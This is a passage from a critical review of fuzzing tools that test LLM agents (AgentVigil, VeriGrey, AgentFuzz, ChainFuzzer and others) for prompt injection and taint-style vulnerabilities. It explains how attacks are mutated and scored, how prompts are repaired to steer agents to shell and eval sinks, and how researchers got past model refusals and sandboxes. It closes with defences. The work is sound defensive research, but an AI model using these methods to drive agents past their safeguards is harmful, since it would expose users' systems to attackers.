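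Testing 30 mutants takes far more than 30 runs, because the fuzzer tries each one on many pairs of user and injection tasks. To save runs on AgentDojo, Wang and colleagues scored each mutant on a random quarter of the user and injection tasks. If they sampled a quarter of the pairs, each mutant took about 36 runs and the search about 1,100. If they sampled a quarter of each list, they kept one pair in sixteen, so each mutant took about nine runs and the search about 270.

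Sampling also makes the scores noisy. With 36 pairs and a true success rate of 65%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the scores don't reliably distinguish a template with a 65% success rate from one with 70%. Some top-scoring templates will have been lucky in their sample. The 173 pairs the search hadn't used provide a check. Against the model the fuzzer had trained on, the five top-scoring templates together succeeded on 65% of these pairs, compared with 34% for AgentDojo's handcrafted attacks.

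### What the corpus and the search each contributed

Most of AgentVigil's advantage over handcrafted attacks on AgentDojo came from its starting corpus. The agent ran on o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The handcrafted attacks succeeded on 38% of the search pairs. The starting corpus succeeded on 63%, a gain of 25 points, and ten rounds of search added another 8 points to reach 71%.

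On VWA-adv, with GPT-4o as the agent's model, the corpus raised the figure by 18 points, from 36% to 54%, and the search raised it by another 16, to 70%. The search contributed more here, possibly because it used more mutants, the corpus was weaker or the tasks were different. The five best templates reached only 60% on the same tasks, so the 70% presumably includes tasks on which only other templates succeeded.

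Wang and colleagues plot progress as coverage, the share of pairs that at least one template has broken so far. Coverage can't fall, and it would tend to rise even if the fuzzer learned nothing. They therefore ran AgentVigil with random seed selection, and coverage rose markedly more slowly. When they replaced the corpus with AgentDojo's handcrafted texts, coverage stopped rising after about four rounds. These results support both the selection rule and the corpus. But they ran no variant that reran the unchanged corpus for the same number of runs, so some of the 8 points on AgentDojo may come from giving unreliable templates more chances.

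The model version can affect the success rate as much as the search does. The main experiment used the December 2024 version of o3-mini. On the January 2025 version, the handcrafted attacks' success rate on the search pairs rose from 38% to 47%, a larger increase than the search had produced. AgentVigil reached 73%, so its lead over the handcrafted attacks shrank from 33 points to 26.

### Poor transfer to other models

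Wang and colleagues then tried the five best templates from each search on agents with other models. They counted a task as broken if any of the five worked. The table gives the results on the held-out tasks, in per cent.

| | o3-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, handcrafted | 34 | 25 | 28 | 8 | – |
| AgentDojo, AgentVigil | 65 | 19 | 43 | 4 | – |
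| VWA-adv, handcrafted | – | 44 | 29 | 51 | 50 |
| VWA-adv, AgentVigil | – | 59 | 54 | 42 | 67 |

The templates transferred well to some models and badly to others. They did worse than the handcrafted texts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both benchmarks and against GPT-4o on AgentDojo. After reading the results, Wang and colleagues suspected that Claude was more vulnerable to simpler texts than to the elaborate ones that worked on OpenAI's models.

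Templates tuned on o3-mini rarely worked on Claude, but the 4% result does not show that the agent is secure. Wang and colleagues ran no search against Claude itself, and simple texts broke half of the tasks on VWA-adv. To assess a particular agent, a tester has to run the fuzzer on that agent.

They also tried the VWA-adv templates on a web agent in a local copy of an open-source shop, where the attacker controlled only a customer review. The agent went to an address the attacker had chosen. This shows that the templates can work outside the benchmark, but one demonstration is not enough to estimate a success rate.

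### Richer feedback in a browser

AgentVigil's only feedback from each run is whether the attack succeeded. Avihay Cohen's *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (October 2025) describes a browser fuzzer that gives the model writing new inputs a record of the last five attempts. The record contains each page, its result and the observations listed earlier, such as the agent's reply and its network requests. The model can then use a failed attempt to improve the next page. For example, if the agent replies that it can't find an element, it has probably understood the instruction, and the next page can correct the reference to that element.

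The fuzzer splits its iterations between exploration and reuse in a fixed ratio. In 30% of iterations, it takes one of 248 prepared page templates at random. In the other 70%, it picks a template based partly on past success and has a language model rewrite it. The probability of picking template $i$ is proportional to $w_i e^{\alpha s_i}$, where $w_i$ is a base weight, $s_i$ is the template's success rate so far and $\alpha$ is 2. When success is rare, this only weakly favors the more successful templates. With equal base weights, a template that works 15% of the time is only 22% more likely to be picked than one that works 5% of the time.

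The results are much less solid than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, all tested AI browsers blocked simple attacks, but even the best failed in 58–74% of cases by the tenth iteration. The body of the paper presents the same numbers as an "illustrative" model with "projected" success rates, and describes the test agent as an in-house simulation. The figures therefore don't measure how any actual browser performs.

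The paper also compares how well three models write attacks, with 100 attempts each. The models succeeded 5, 8 and 15 times, with their first successes on attempts 23, 18 and 7 respectively. The paper describes these data as illustrative too. Its example significance test reports a chi-square value of 8.47, but the printed counts and formula give 5.6, just below the value needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Even if the counts were real measurements, they would be weak evidence that a stronger model writes better attacks.

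The pages are partly realistic. They open in a real browser, which runs their scripts and applies their styling, and the oracle checks whether the agent clicked a planted element, so it doesn't need to interpret the agent's reply. But the pages come from templates built around that element, and the test agent can perform only a few actions, such as clicking and scrolling. The agent also receives the page as text, which removes much of the realism the browser provides.

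### Tool sequences as feedback in VeriGrey

VeriGrey, released in March 2026, provides better evidence that extra feedback helps. Zhang and colleagues wrap each tool in a small piece of code that logs the call and then lets it proceed. This makes the fuzzer greybox, so it is better suited to developers testing their own agent than to outsiders without access to the code.

A mutant that fails but produces a new tool sequence becomes a seed. VeriGrey calculates how many mutants to make from that seed by adding one for a tool that no earlier run called, one for a new transition between two tools and one for a new sequence as a whole.

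Suppose the user has asked the mailbox assistant only to summarize the mail, and the assistant has taken the same three actions in every run so far: list, open, open. It can also send messages but hasn't yet done so.

| Next run | What is new | Mutations earned |
|---|---|---|
| list, open, open, open | the sequence | 1 |
| list, open, list, open | the sequence and a transition | 2 |
| list, open, open, send | the sequence, a transition and a tool | 3 |

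The last run may still count as a failure, for example because the message went to the wrong address. But it shows that the assistant can be led to send something, and a fuzzer that received only success or failure as feedback would treat it like the other two.

VeriGrey writes each mutant to fit the task the user has given the agent, whereas AgentVigil looks for templates that work on many tasks. The model that writes VeriGrey's mutants receives the previous attempt, the resulting tool calls and a guess at the user's request. This assumes that the attacker knows or can guess what the user will ask. That is reasonable for a developer looking for the worst case, but an attacker who sends the same email to thousands of strangers knows less about what each of them will ask.

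### The 582 campaigns

Zhang and colleagues tested two fuzzers on three models, running one campaign per fuzzer and model for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, or 582 campaigns in total. In each campaign, the user's request stayed fixed and the fuzzer had up to 100 runs to reach every attacker goal in that environment, so there were at most 58,200 runs. Campaigns had 8.7 goals on average. The 2024 version of AgentDojo averages 6.5 per user task, so the study probably used a later version.

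The comparison fuzzer was a black-box tool written for the study and inspired by AgentVigil, whose code wasn't public at the time. It mutated each seed once, kept every mutant and ignored the tool calls. The results are the average percentage of goals reached per campaign.

| Model | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7 | 70.7 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
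| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6 | 81.7 | 14.1 |

VeriGrey did better than the black-box fuzzer with all three models, but the 33-point gain with GPT-4.1 was unusually large. It also isn't a gain over AgentVigil itself, because the black-box fuzzer lacks both AgentVigil's scoring and selection rule and its starting corpus. That corpus alone added 25 points in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues start both of their fuzzers from a single fixed template, filled in with each goal.

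The differences between models are also hard to interpret because the same model ran the agent and wrote the attacks in each VeriGrey campaign. The high figure for Qwen-3 could mean that it is easy to attack, writes good attacks, or both.

A goal counts as reached if the agent carried it out at least once in the campaign, which is a much weaker standard than requiring the attack to work reliably. If the fuzzer divided its 100 runs evenly among 8.7 goals, each would get about 11.5 runs. An attack with a 10% trigger probability would then succeed at least once about 70% of the time, and one with 4% about 37% of the time. Those figures are close to the two results for GPT-4.1. They aren't estimates of the actual probabilities, because real goals differ in difficulty and the fuzzer's inputs change as it learns, but they show that a fuzzer can reach 70.7% of goals with attacks that usually fail.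 For the same reason, the 70.7% isn't comparable with AgentVigil's 71%, which comes from a different model and from templates tried across many pairs.

### Which part of VeriGrey matters most

To test the effect of each idea separately, Zhang and colleagues reran the 97 campaigns with GPT-4.1 twice, once without the tool-sequence feedback and once without the mutation method. The table also gives results by goal difficulty, in per cent.

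| | All goals | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 70.7 | 88.1 | 30.1 | 43.3 |
| Without feedback | 59.6 | 79.1 | 20.2 | 21.6 |
| Without the mutation method | 44.0 | 60.2 | 10.1 | 13.4 |
| Black-box fuzzer | 37.7 | 55.2 | 7.6 | 11.3 |

The mutation method matters more than the feedback. Removing it causes a drop of 26.7 points (the paper gives 25.8), compared with 11.1 for removing the feedback. The feedback also appears to work better with good mutations. It adds 11 points when combined with the mutation method, but the version with feedback and ordinary mutations is only about 6 points ahead of the black-box fuzzer. This may be because the agent ignores most ordinary mutants, which then produce the same tool sequence and give the fuzzer no new information.

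Feedback has its largest effect on hard goals, where it doubles the success rate from 21.6% to 43.3%. Zhang and colleagues say this is because searching for new tool sequences favours long ones, which hard goals tend to need. Easy goals had less room for improvement, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, since medium goals had as much room as hard ones and gained less than half as many percentage points. The difficulty labels are also imperfect. They come from a human judgement of how many steps a goal needs and how sensitive it is, yet every version of the fuzzer reached more of the hard goals than of the medium ones.

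The overall averages also depend on the mix of tasks. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey reached every Slack goal but only 48.2% of the Workspace goals, and Workspace accounts for 40 of the 97 campaigns. Each combination of fuzzer and model got only one campaign per user task, so the results don't show how much repeated campaigns on the same task would vary.

### Searching with a defence switched on

The two teams tested defences differently. Wang and colleagues ran AgentVigil on an undefended agent, then replayed the resulting templates on a defended one. One simple defence, repeating the user's request after each tool call, reduced AgentVigil's success rate on o3-mini from 71% to 12%, below the 21% that the handcrafted texts achieved.

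Zhang and colleagues left the same kind of defence on during the search, using GPT-4.1 and a random third of the user tasks, and VeriGrey's success rate fell only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A tester who only replayed old attacks could therefore think the defence much stronger than it is. The experiments differ in too many other ways to measure how much of the gap comes from searching with the defence on. Doing so also wasn't enough by itself, since the black-box fuzzer did the same and its success rate still fell from 41.2% to 17.4%.

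A tool filter was more effective. Before the model reads any untrusted data, the filter has it choose which tools the task needs and blocks the rest. This reduced VeriGrey's success rate to 17.4%. Without an attack, the agent completed 81.7% of user tasks with the filter and 85.0% without it. A detector for injected text reduced VeriGrey's success rate to 21.6%, but the agent then completed only 50.4% of user tasks without an attack. An agent that completes fewer tasks also gives an attacker fewer opportunities, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the task completion rate.

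### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues also ran VeriGrey on two widely used agents. One was Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which they ran with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. They gave it one bug to fix, put one outside tool under the attacker's control and defined five easy and five hard goals, with a budget of 50 runs for each group. VeriGrey reached nine goals and the black-box fuzzer reached six. Both reached all the easy goals, but VeriGrey reached four of the hard ones and the black-box fuzzer reached one.

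Ten goals are too few for a firm comparison. VeriGrey reached every goal that the other fuzzer reached, plus three more. If the two were equally good, three differences would all favor the same fuzzer one time in four.

With a tool filter, VeriGrey reached five goals and the black-box fuzzer reached three, including one it had missed without the filter. The filter is unlikely to have made the attack easier, so chance probably explains why the black-box fuzzer reached that goal only with the filter. Repeating either campaign could have given a different count.

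OpenClaw is a personal assistant that users extend with downloadable skills. From 74 skills that security scanners had flagged, Zhang and colleagues chose ten whose harmful behaviour would be visible in the trace, and wrote an oracle for each. Only one of the ten original skills worked on the assistant, whichever of three models it used. With up to 20 runs per skill, VeriGrey found working versions of all ten on Kimi-K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2.

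These three models are the newest in any of the experiments, though all have had successors since. The results show that an agent can resist a published attack and still follow a modified version of it. They don't support a ranking of the models, whose results differ by only one or two skills. The experiment also had no black-box fuzzer for comparison, and the ten skills aren't a representative sample, since eight of them aimed to install malicious software.

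## Tests of open-source agent applications

AgentDojo relies on attacker goals written by hand, but a tester who has an application's source code can derive the goals from the code. The tester can search it for sinks, such as calls that run a shell command or query a database, and aim the fuzzer at each one. A few added lines of code record the arguments of every such call, so the tester can see whether the test input reached the sink, regardless of what the agent replies.

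Suppose the mailbox assistant also has a calculator that uses Python's `eval` function to work out sums. `eval` executes the text it receives as code, so anyone who controls the calculator's input can run programs on the server. A tester with the source code can find every `eval` in seconds, without having to guess that the weakness exists, as a black-box tester would. It is harder to write an ordinary request that makes the model choose the calculator and pass it the test data.

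This kind of test finds only harms that pass through a listed sink. For example, a fuzzer that monitors only `eval` and the shell does not detect when the assistant emails the agenda to a stranger.

### How AgentFuzz aims at a sink

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that looks for *taint-style vulnerabilities*, in which an attacker's input flows into a sink without adequate checks. The attacker here is a malicious user who can send requests to the agent but can't change its code.

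The fuzzer starts from a fixed list of library functions that run shell commands, execute code, send network requests, fill in templates or query databases. It finds each place where the application calls one of them (a *callsite*) and follows the callers backwards to build a call chain, such as the one from the calculator to `eval`. Many chains stay incomplete because agent programs often look up a tool by the name the model returned, and static analysis (reading the code without running it) can't determine which tool that will be.

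A language model then turns each chain into a seed. It gets one worked example, infers from the class and method names what the component is for, and writes a request that should need it. For the calculator, this is a request to evaluate some arithmetic. The fuzzer runs the agent on each seed, records which methods the agent called, and computes a score:

$$F = \alpha S + \beta x^{-k} - (\gamma n_s + \eta n_c)$$

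$S$ is a semantic score, a language model's rating from 0 to 10 of how well the methods in the record match the purpose of the target component. $x$ is the shortest distance from any of those methods to the sink, along the paths execution can take through the code. If the analysis found no path, the distance is infinite and the second term is zero. The last part lowers the score each time the fuzzer picks the seed ($n_s$) or its call chain ($n_c$), so the search doesn't get stuck. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5, $\gamma$ to 0.2, $\eta$ to 0.1 and $k$ to 1.

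With these settings, the semantic score matters far more than the distance, as two made-up seeds for different chains show.

| Seed | Semantic score | Distance to sink | Times picked | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

Seed B came within one step of the sink, but the distance term can add at most 0.5 when the distance is one or more, while the semantic term can add 5. B's score would match A's only after the fuzzer had picked A seven times. TrustProbe, which adapts this formula, puts both measures on the same ten-point scale.

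The fuzzer can change the chosen seed in two ways. If the agent called the wrong component, a language model rewrites the request to fit the right one, using a history of its earlier attempts on that seed. If the agent called the right component but a condition in the code kept execution from reaching the sink, rewording is unlikely to help. For example, the calculator might evaluate only text that begins with a certain keyword. In such cases, AgentFuzz runs the component while tracking how each value depends on the input, and a constraint solver computes an input that satisfies the condition. The fuzzer then finds the longest piece of text shared by the request and the old argument, and replaces it in the request with the computed input.

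Once a request reaches the sink, the fuzzer stops making changes of this kind. It then inserts a harmless test value and checks whether the value reaches the sink. The search for that callsite ends the first time it does, so $k$ in the general loop is 1.

### What AgentFuzz found

Liu and colleagues tested 20 open-source applications with web interfaces, each with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub. Both the agents and the fuzzer used GPT-4o. Among 828 callsites, AgentFuzz reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 applications. The researchers checked all 34 by hand and found no false alarms. By publication, 23 had numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

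The researchers also replaced the harmless test values with harmful ones, because a model that evaluates a sum may refuse to run an obvious attack. All 34 vulnerabilities were exploitable. Half needed no further work, but for the others they had to bypass the model's refusals, a restricted execution environment or both. Several applications relied on instructing the model to reject dangerous requests where a check in the code was possible.

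A comparison with an older tool, LLMSmith, shows why running the agent matters. LLMSmith relies mostly on static analysis and reports a vulnerability wherever it finds a chain from a user interface to a sink. On the same applications, ten of its 342 reports were correct. Many of the others involved arguments that a user couldn't control or that the application checked first. But AgentFuzz found more real vulnerabilities partly because it checks for more sinks. LLMSmith looks for only three functions, which accounted for 16 of the 25 vulnerabilities it missed.

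Liu and colleagues then removed one part of AgentFuzz at a time.

| Version | Findings |
|---|---|
| Full AgentFuzz | 34 |
| Seed choice by distance alone | 27 |
| Random seed choice | 26 |
| No mutation | 25 |
| Generic starting inputs | 19 |

The initial seeds found 25 of the 34 vulnerabilities without any mutation, so most of the success came from writing a good request for each call chain. AgentVigil's starting corpus made a similarly large contribution on AgentDojo. Choosing seeds by distance alone was hardly better than choosing them at random. Liu and colleagues explain that seeds that call the wrong component often all get a distance score of zero, even when some are much closer in meaning to the right request. The study reports only one set of results for each version, so a difference of one finding could easily be chance.

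### AgentFuzz's costs and misses

Liu and colleagues set a budget of five minutes per callsite. Over 828 callsites this comes to 69.0 hours, almost exactly the 69.01 CPU hours they report, so the total mostly reflects the limit they set. They also report an average "time to exposure" of 121.8 minutes per vulnerability, which is the total time divided by 34 findings. It can't be the length of an individual search if each one stops after five minutes. The average is useful for planning a campaign, but it doesn't show how long a successful search takes.

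In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, AgentFuzz took about 85 seconds per attempt. At that speed, it would make three or four attempts per callsite in five minutes, too few for the penalty term to change the order of the two seeds in the example above.

AgentFuzz used an average of 0.69 million tokens per application, costing at most $6.90. For all 20 applications, the total was 13.8 million tokens and no more than $138, or about 406,000 tokens and $4 per finding. These figures exclude the time the researchers spent adding recording code to every application by hand and checking each report.

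To estimate how much the fuzzer had missed, Liu and colleagues read the code at 83 randomly chosen callsites where it had found nothing. At 78 of them, a user couldn't control the sink's input, at four the application checked the input strictly enough, and the last was a real vulnerability that the fuzzer had missed. They take this as a sign of high recall, meaning that the fuzzer finds most of the vulnerabilities present.

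The reported recall of 97% is based on only 35 vulnerabilities, the 34 that AgentFuzz found and one that it missed, so it can't account for any others. The sample of 83 callsites supports a weaker conclusion. If each finding corresponds to one callsite, 794 callsites had no finding, and one miss in 83 would scale up to about ten missed vulnerabilities. The 95% upper bound is a little over 40, more than AgentFuzz found.

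The vulnerability AgentFuzz missed was in Devika, an AI coding assistant. Triggering it takes two messages in the same chat. The application stores test data from the first message, and that data reaches the sink during the second. AgentFuzz tests one request at a time, so it couldn't follow this path.

### ChainFuzzer's search for tool chains

ChainFuzzer, released in March 2026, looks for data that passes through several tools before it reaches a sink. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is a reasonable part of the task, but together they let a stranger's file run on the user's machine.

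ChainFuzzer's first stage finds tools that contain a sink, using the same list of library functions as AgentFuzz. A tool qualifies only if its own input can influence the sink's arguments, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't count. ChainFuzzer then works backwards and links two tools if the second can use something the first returns, such as a web address. It also links them if the first can store content, for instance in a file or database, that the second later reads or executes.

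These rules produce many pointless combinations, because almost any tool that returns text could feed any tool that accepts text. A language model therefore discards chains that no plausible task would need. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand, ten from each application. They found that 714 of the 740 links between tools were correct, and that 183 chains had no incorrect links. The check didn't measure how many genuine chains the rules or the language model missed.

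### Repairing a prompt from its trace

A chain in the code is of little use to the tester if the agent won't follow it, so in the second stage ChainFuzzer writes a prompt for each chain, runs the agent and compares the trace with the intended sequence of tools. A language model describes the first problem as a constraint. In another call, the model edits the part of the prompt related to that problem and keeps the part that worked.

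Suppose the intended chain saves a script and then runs it, but the trace shows that the agent tried to run it first. The constraint is that the file must exist before it can be run, so the new prompt asks the agent to save the script before running it. Other constraints cover a step that ignores an earlier result, an argument in the wrong format, or an agent that takes a different route. The agent may also stop to ask the user for approval. This could be a deliberate safeguard, and Wu and colleagues don't explain how a repaired prompt deals with it.

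The repair ends when the agent has followed the whole chain in five consecutive runs or when the budget runs out. The five-run rule accepts some fairly unreliable prompts and rejects others that would be good enough. ChainFuzzer accepted prompts for 2,213 of its 2,388 chains.

Wu and colleagues tested the repair method on the same 200 chains, running the agent ten times on each prompt. The agent followed the intended chain in 27.05% of runs before repair and 95.45% after. The share of prompts that passed five runs in a row rose from 9.5% to 92.5%. If every unrepaired prompt had worked 27% of the time, only about one in 700 would have passed five in a row, so a few must already have been reliable and most of the others rarely worked.

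This is good evidence that traces help to steer an agent, because the second measurement used new runs. However, the prompts tell the agent step by step which tools to call. They show that the agent can follow a chain when asked, but not how often an ordinary user would ask for one. This matters most when the attacker controls only a web page or file and depends on an unsuspecting user to start the right sequence.

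### What the oracles accept as evidence

In the third stage, ChainFuzzer places test data in the user's message or in outside content that a tool reads. It runs the agent and applies an oracle chosen for the type of sink. If the model refuses or weakens the test data, the fuzzer changes that data, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and retries until the oracle fires or the budget runs out.

Every oracle requires the agent to reach the sink with arguments that the test data influenced. Most also require something further.

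| Type of sink | Further evidence required | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | none | 121 |
| Network request | the destination is an internal address or one chosen for the test | 97 |
| Code execution | the test code has its expected effect | 79 |
| Database query | a visible effect, such as extra rows or a characteristic error | 45 |
| Template | the expected effect appears in the output | 23 |

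The largest group of findings, a third of the total, comes from the weakest oracle, which detects that test data influenced a shell command but not whether the command did anything harmful. The operating system might have blocked the command, or the test data might have ended up as a harmless part of it. The database oracle is also quite permissive, because an error can show that the test data disrupted a query without showing that an attacker could read or change records.

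TrustProbe checks separately for a harmful effect. Liu and colleagues did this by hand, which was practical for their 34 findings but would take much longer for the 365 in ChainFuzzer. ChainFuzzer reports no such check of the complete set, and no CVE numbers or confirmations from developers.

### ChainFuzzer's 365 findings

Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 applications with at least 2,000 GitHub stars each. The agents used GPT-5.1 and the fuzzer used GPT-4o.

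| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools in the 20 applications | 998 |
| Tools with a sink that their input can reach | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Stable prompts | 2,213 |
| Findings | 365 |
| Findings that used several tools | 302 |

The findings affected 19 of the 20 applications. Wu and colleagues conclude that testing one tool at a time would miss most of the vulnerabilities, since 302 of the 365 needed several tools. How far this is true depends on what they count as one vulnerability. They call the findings unique but don't define "unique", and since there are 365 findings for only 199 tools with sinks, some tools must appear in several findings.

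If three chains lead to the same unprotected shell command, a developer might fix all three with one check. Testing that tool alone would also have exposed the problem, but not the three routes, which show where untrusted data enters. The chains aren't three separate defects in the same sense as AgentFuzz's findings, which belong to individual callsites.

For the same reason, 365 findings against 34 doesn't show that ChainFuzzer is ten times better than AgentFuzz. The two studies share 13 applications, which produced 31 of AgentFuzz's findings. But the studies used different models and possibly different versions of the applications, and Wu and colleagues didn't run AgentFuzz themselves. Comparing the tools on the same versions and counting distinct sinks would be much more informative.

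The attacker's position also affects how serious a finding is. In 225 of ChainFuzzer's findings the test data came from the user, and 135 of these involved shell commands or code execution. This is a serious problem if the agent runs on a shared server and the user is a stranger. If the user runs the agent on a personal computer and asked it to run code, the same behaviour may be what the tool is for. Liu and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by choosing only applications with web interfaces. In ChainFuzzer's other 140 findings the test data came from outside content. These are easier to regard as vulnerabilities in either setting, if a user would start the chain.

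### The price of a ChainFuzzer finding

The experiment took 68 hours, 236,000 tool calls and 120.8 million tokens. Dividing by the 365 findings gives about 11 minutes, 650 tool calls and 331,000 tokens per finding. These averages include the work on chains that produced no findings, so they don't measure what one successful search used. The first finding in an application took 0.32 hours on average, or about 19 minutes. Wu and colleagues apparently got this figure by dividing a total of 6.4 hours by all 20 applications, although one had no findings.

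Accepting the 2,213 stable prompts took at least 11,065 runs, because each prompt needed five consecutive successes. This minimum excludes failed runs during repair, runs for the 175 chains without an accepted prompt, and every run with test data. The chains in the hand-checked sample averaged 3.7 links, or 4.7 tools if each chain is a simple sequence. At that length, the acceptance runs alone would have used about 52,000 tool calls, more than a fifth of the total.

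The token count is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues don't specify whether it covers the agents, the fuzzer or both. It works out at about 512 tokens per tool call, which seems low for an agent that has to read its instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results before each call. They also don't break the count down by the three stages, so a tester can't tell how many tokens were used to make prompts stable.

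Wu and colleagues' most serious omission is that they don't give the fixed limits at which the repair loop and the search with test data stop. ChainFuzzer produced about one finding for every six stable prompts. The remaining prompts may have failed because the application checked its inputs, the model refused, the results duplicated other findings or the fuzzer stopped too early. Without the limits, readers can't judge how much weight to give these negative results.

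The experiment is also difficult to repeat because the ChainFuzzer article has only the placeholder "xxx" where the link to the code should be. The code for *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, by contrast, has been public since June 2025, together with the addresses and versions of the applications.

### How reliable is a confirmed finding?

Wu and colleagues describe all 365 vulnerabilities as reproducible, but the five-run rule applies only to following the tool chain with a stable prompt, not to the harmful effect. After the fuzzer adds test data, the model may refuse or follow a different tool chain, and the search ends the first time the oracle detects a harmful effect. Each reported vulnerability therefore combines a prompt that reliably makes the agent use certain tools with test data that may have worked only once.

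Wu and colleagues drew 100 confirmed findings, 20 for each type of sink, and compared two ways of using five runs on each. Repeating the original test data five times triggered the oracle in 91 of 500 runs (18.2%), while running five changed versions once each triggered it in 443 of 500 (88.6%). The improvement was large for every type of sink.

| Type of sink | Original test data | Changed test data |
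|---|---|---|
| Shell command | 10% | 86% |
| Code execution | 7% | 82% |
| Network request | 29% | 91% |
| Template | 24% | 94% |
| Database query | 21% | 90% |

But the full system had already succeeded on all 100 cases, in many of them presumably by changing the test data, so the sample excluded chains on which every change failed. The 88.6% therefore applies only to chains where the method was known to work, and the rate on a new chain could be far lower. No changed version ran more than once, so the figure isn't a replay rate either, and some versions might work only occasionally.

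A better experiment would start with a random sample of the 2,213 stable prompts, including those without a finding. The tester would give both methods the same number of runs, save the first version that succeeds, and then run that version unchanged another 20 times. Comparing the two methods would measure how much changing the data helps on new chains. The 20 reruns would give each finding a replay rate, which a developer needs to tell whether a later fix has worked.

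The ablation experiments provide some independent support for changing the test data. Wu and colleagues removed each part of the system in turn.

| Version | Findings | Types of sink |
|---|---|---|
| Full ChainFuzzer | 365 | 5 |
| No chain extraction | 63 | 3 |
| No prompt repair | 96 | 4 |
| No changes to the test data | 132 | 5 |

When the system did not change the test data, it lost almost two thirds of its findings but still covered every type of sink. Without prompt repair, it kept 26% of its findings, close to the 27% of runs in which unrepaired prompts followed their chains. This fits the idea that getting the agent to the sink is the main obstacle at that stage.

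The first ablation is less informative. Without chain extraction, the system reported 63 findings, the same as the number of single-tool findings in the full experiment. If removing chain extraction leaves a fuzzer that tests tools one by one, it can't report any multi-tool findings, and the loss of 302 findings follows from the design. Wu and colleagues don't report whether all versions had the same budget. A smaller version might have done better if it had used the saved runs for more attempts.

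Wu and colleagues name two limits. Results depend on the environment, since a blocked network connection or a missing password can hide a vulnerability. The language model in the fuzzer also makes mistakes, and they regard their results with GPT-4o as a lower bound because a stronger model should find more. This is reasonable for missed vulnerabilities, but a stronger model wouldn't correct for a weak oracle or for several findings that share one defect.

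### Skills, longer conversations and exhausted resources

Later tools apply the same approach to inputs that AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer don't cover. Wang and colleagues used TrustProbe on 11 open-source agents that load skills. They found 1,566 paths from a skill to a sink in the source code and grouped them by sink function into 202 targets. The fuzzer confirmed 104 vulnerabilities.

They then gave the agents the text of the same skills as ordinary user messages, and only 33 of the 104 attacks still worked. Installed skills evidently influence agents differently from chat requests, partly because some agent programs tell the model to read a matching skill and follow it. A tester who fuzzes only user messages could miss most of these problems. The exact share is uncertain because the fuzzer had adapted the texts to skills and did not search again for messages that would work in the chat.

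Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents take the vulnerable paths when running real skills. There is no such evidence for ChainFuzzer's chains. They collected 633 skills from public sites and ran 2,963 combinations of skills and agents. In 743 of these (25.1%), the agent took a path that the fuzzer had identified as vulnerable. These runs show that the paths aren't confined to artificial prompts, though taking one isn't in itself an attack. The researchers turned 15 cases into complete attacks by making small changes to the skills.

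*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks that need several messages, like the one AgentFuzz missed in Devika. The system builds a graph of an application's components, known weaknesses and defences to select paths worth testing. It then writes a conversation that leads the agent to the right point before the test data arrives. On five coding agents, 44 of the 70 selected paths produced a confirmed vulnerability, and the process took about 40 minutes per agent.

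AgentLens's success rate of 63% is much higher than ChainFuzzer's rate of about 15 findings per 100 candidate chains, but AgentLens starts with more information, including public reports of vulnerabilities in other agents. The researchers compared AgentLens with AgentFuzz on only one application, LangFlow, where AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities and AgentFuzz found three. A purely static tool found none that the researchers could confirm. The LangFlow results show that AgentFuzz misses some vulnerabilities, but the ratio of 11 to three could be very different in other applications.

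A user can exhaust a server's memory or storage with a request that looks harmless but makes the agent do excessive work. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, analyse how an agent's code acquires and releases resources, then direct a fuzzer at the weak points. Their tool, AgentDoS, found 36 such vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents, and 15 have CVE numbers so far. These failures don't require the attacker's data to reach a particular argument, so a marker in an argument would be poor evidence, and the oracle has to depend on the resources used.

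### Checks at the tool boundary

Fuzzers that reach sinks through a model also show where a defence is likely to hold. Wu and colleagues advise developers to put checks at the boundaries between tools and directly before each sink, because the wording of a prompt doesn't reliably control what the model passes on. A tool that needs to run one program should accept only values for a fixed command, not free text. A tool that fetches web pages should contact only approved hosts.

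They also recommend recording where data came from as it moves between tools. The agent program could label everything that came from a user or a web page, and refuse to use a labelled value as a database query. A later tool would read only the results it needs, instead of any file in the shared workspace. This would block the route in the patch example even if the model did not treat the downloaded file as suspicious.

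Liu and colleagues recommend removing unnecessary sinks first. A calculator, for example, doesn't need `eval` because it can use a library that evaluates only mathematical expressions. If an application must execute code, they recommend an isolated environment with limited resources, or strict input checks where isolation would add too much overhead. Isolating only the code-execution tool isn't enough, since they also found dangerous sinks in other components, such as the code that interprets the model's replies.

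An approval step can help if it accounts for where the request came from. Eight of the 11 agents that Wang and colleagues studied had configurable approval controls, but none of the 11 checked skill content or tracked its origin on the way to a sink. When an agent did consider that a program came from a skill, it treated this as a reason to grant permission. OpenClaw, for example, has a setting that lets programs bundled with an installed skill run without the user's approval.

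## Fuzzing for failures that need no attacker

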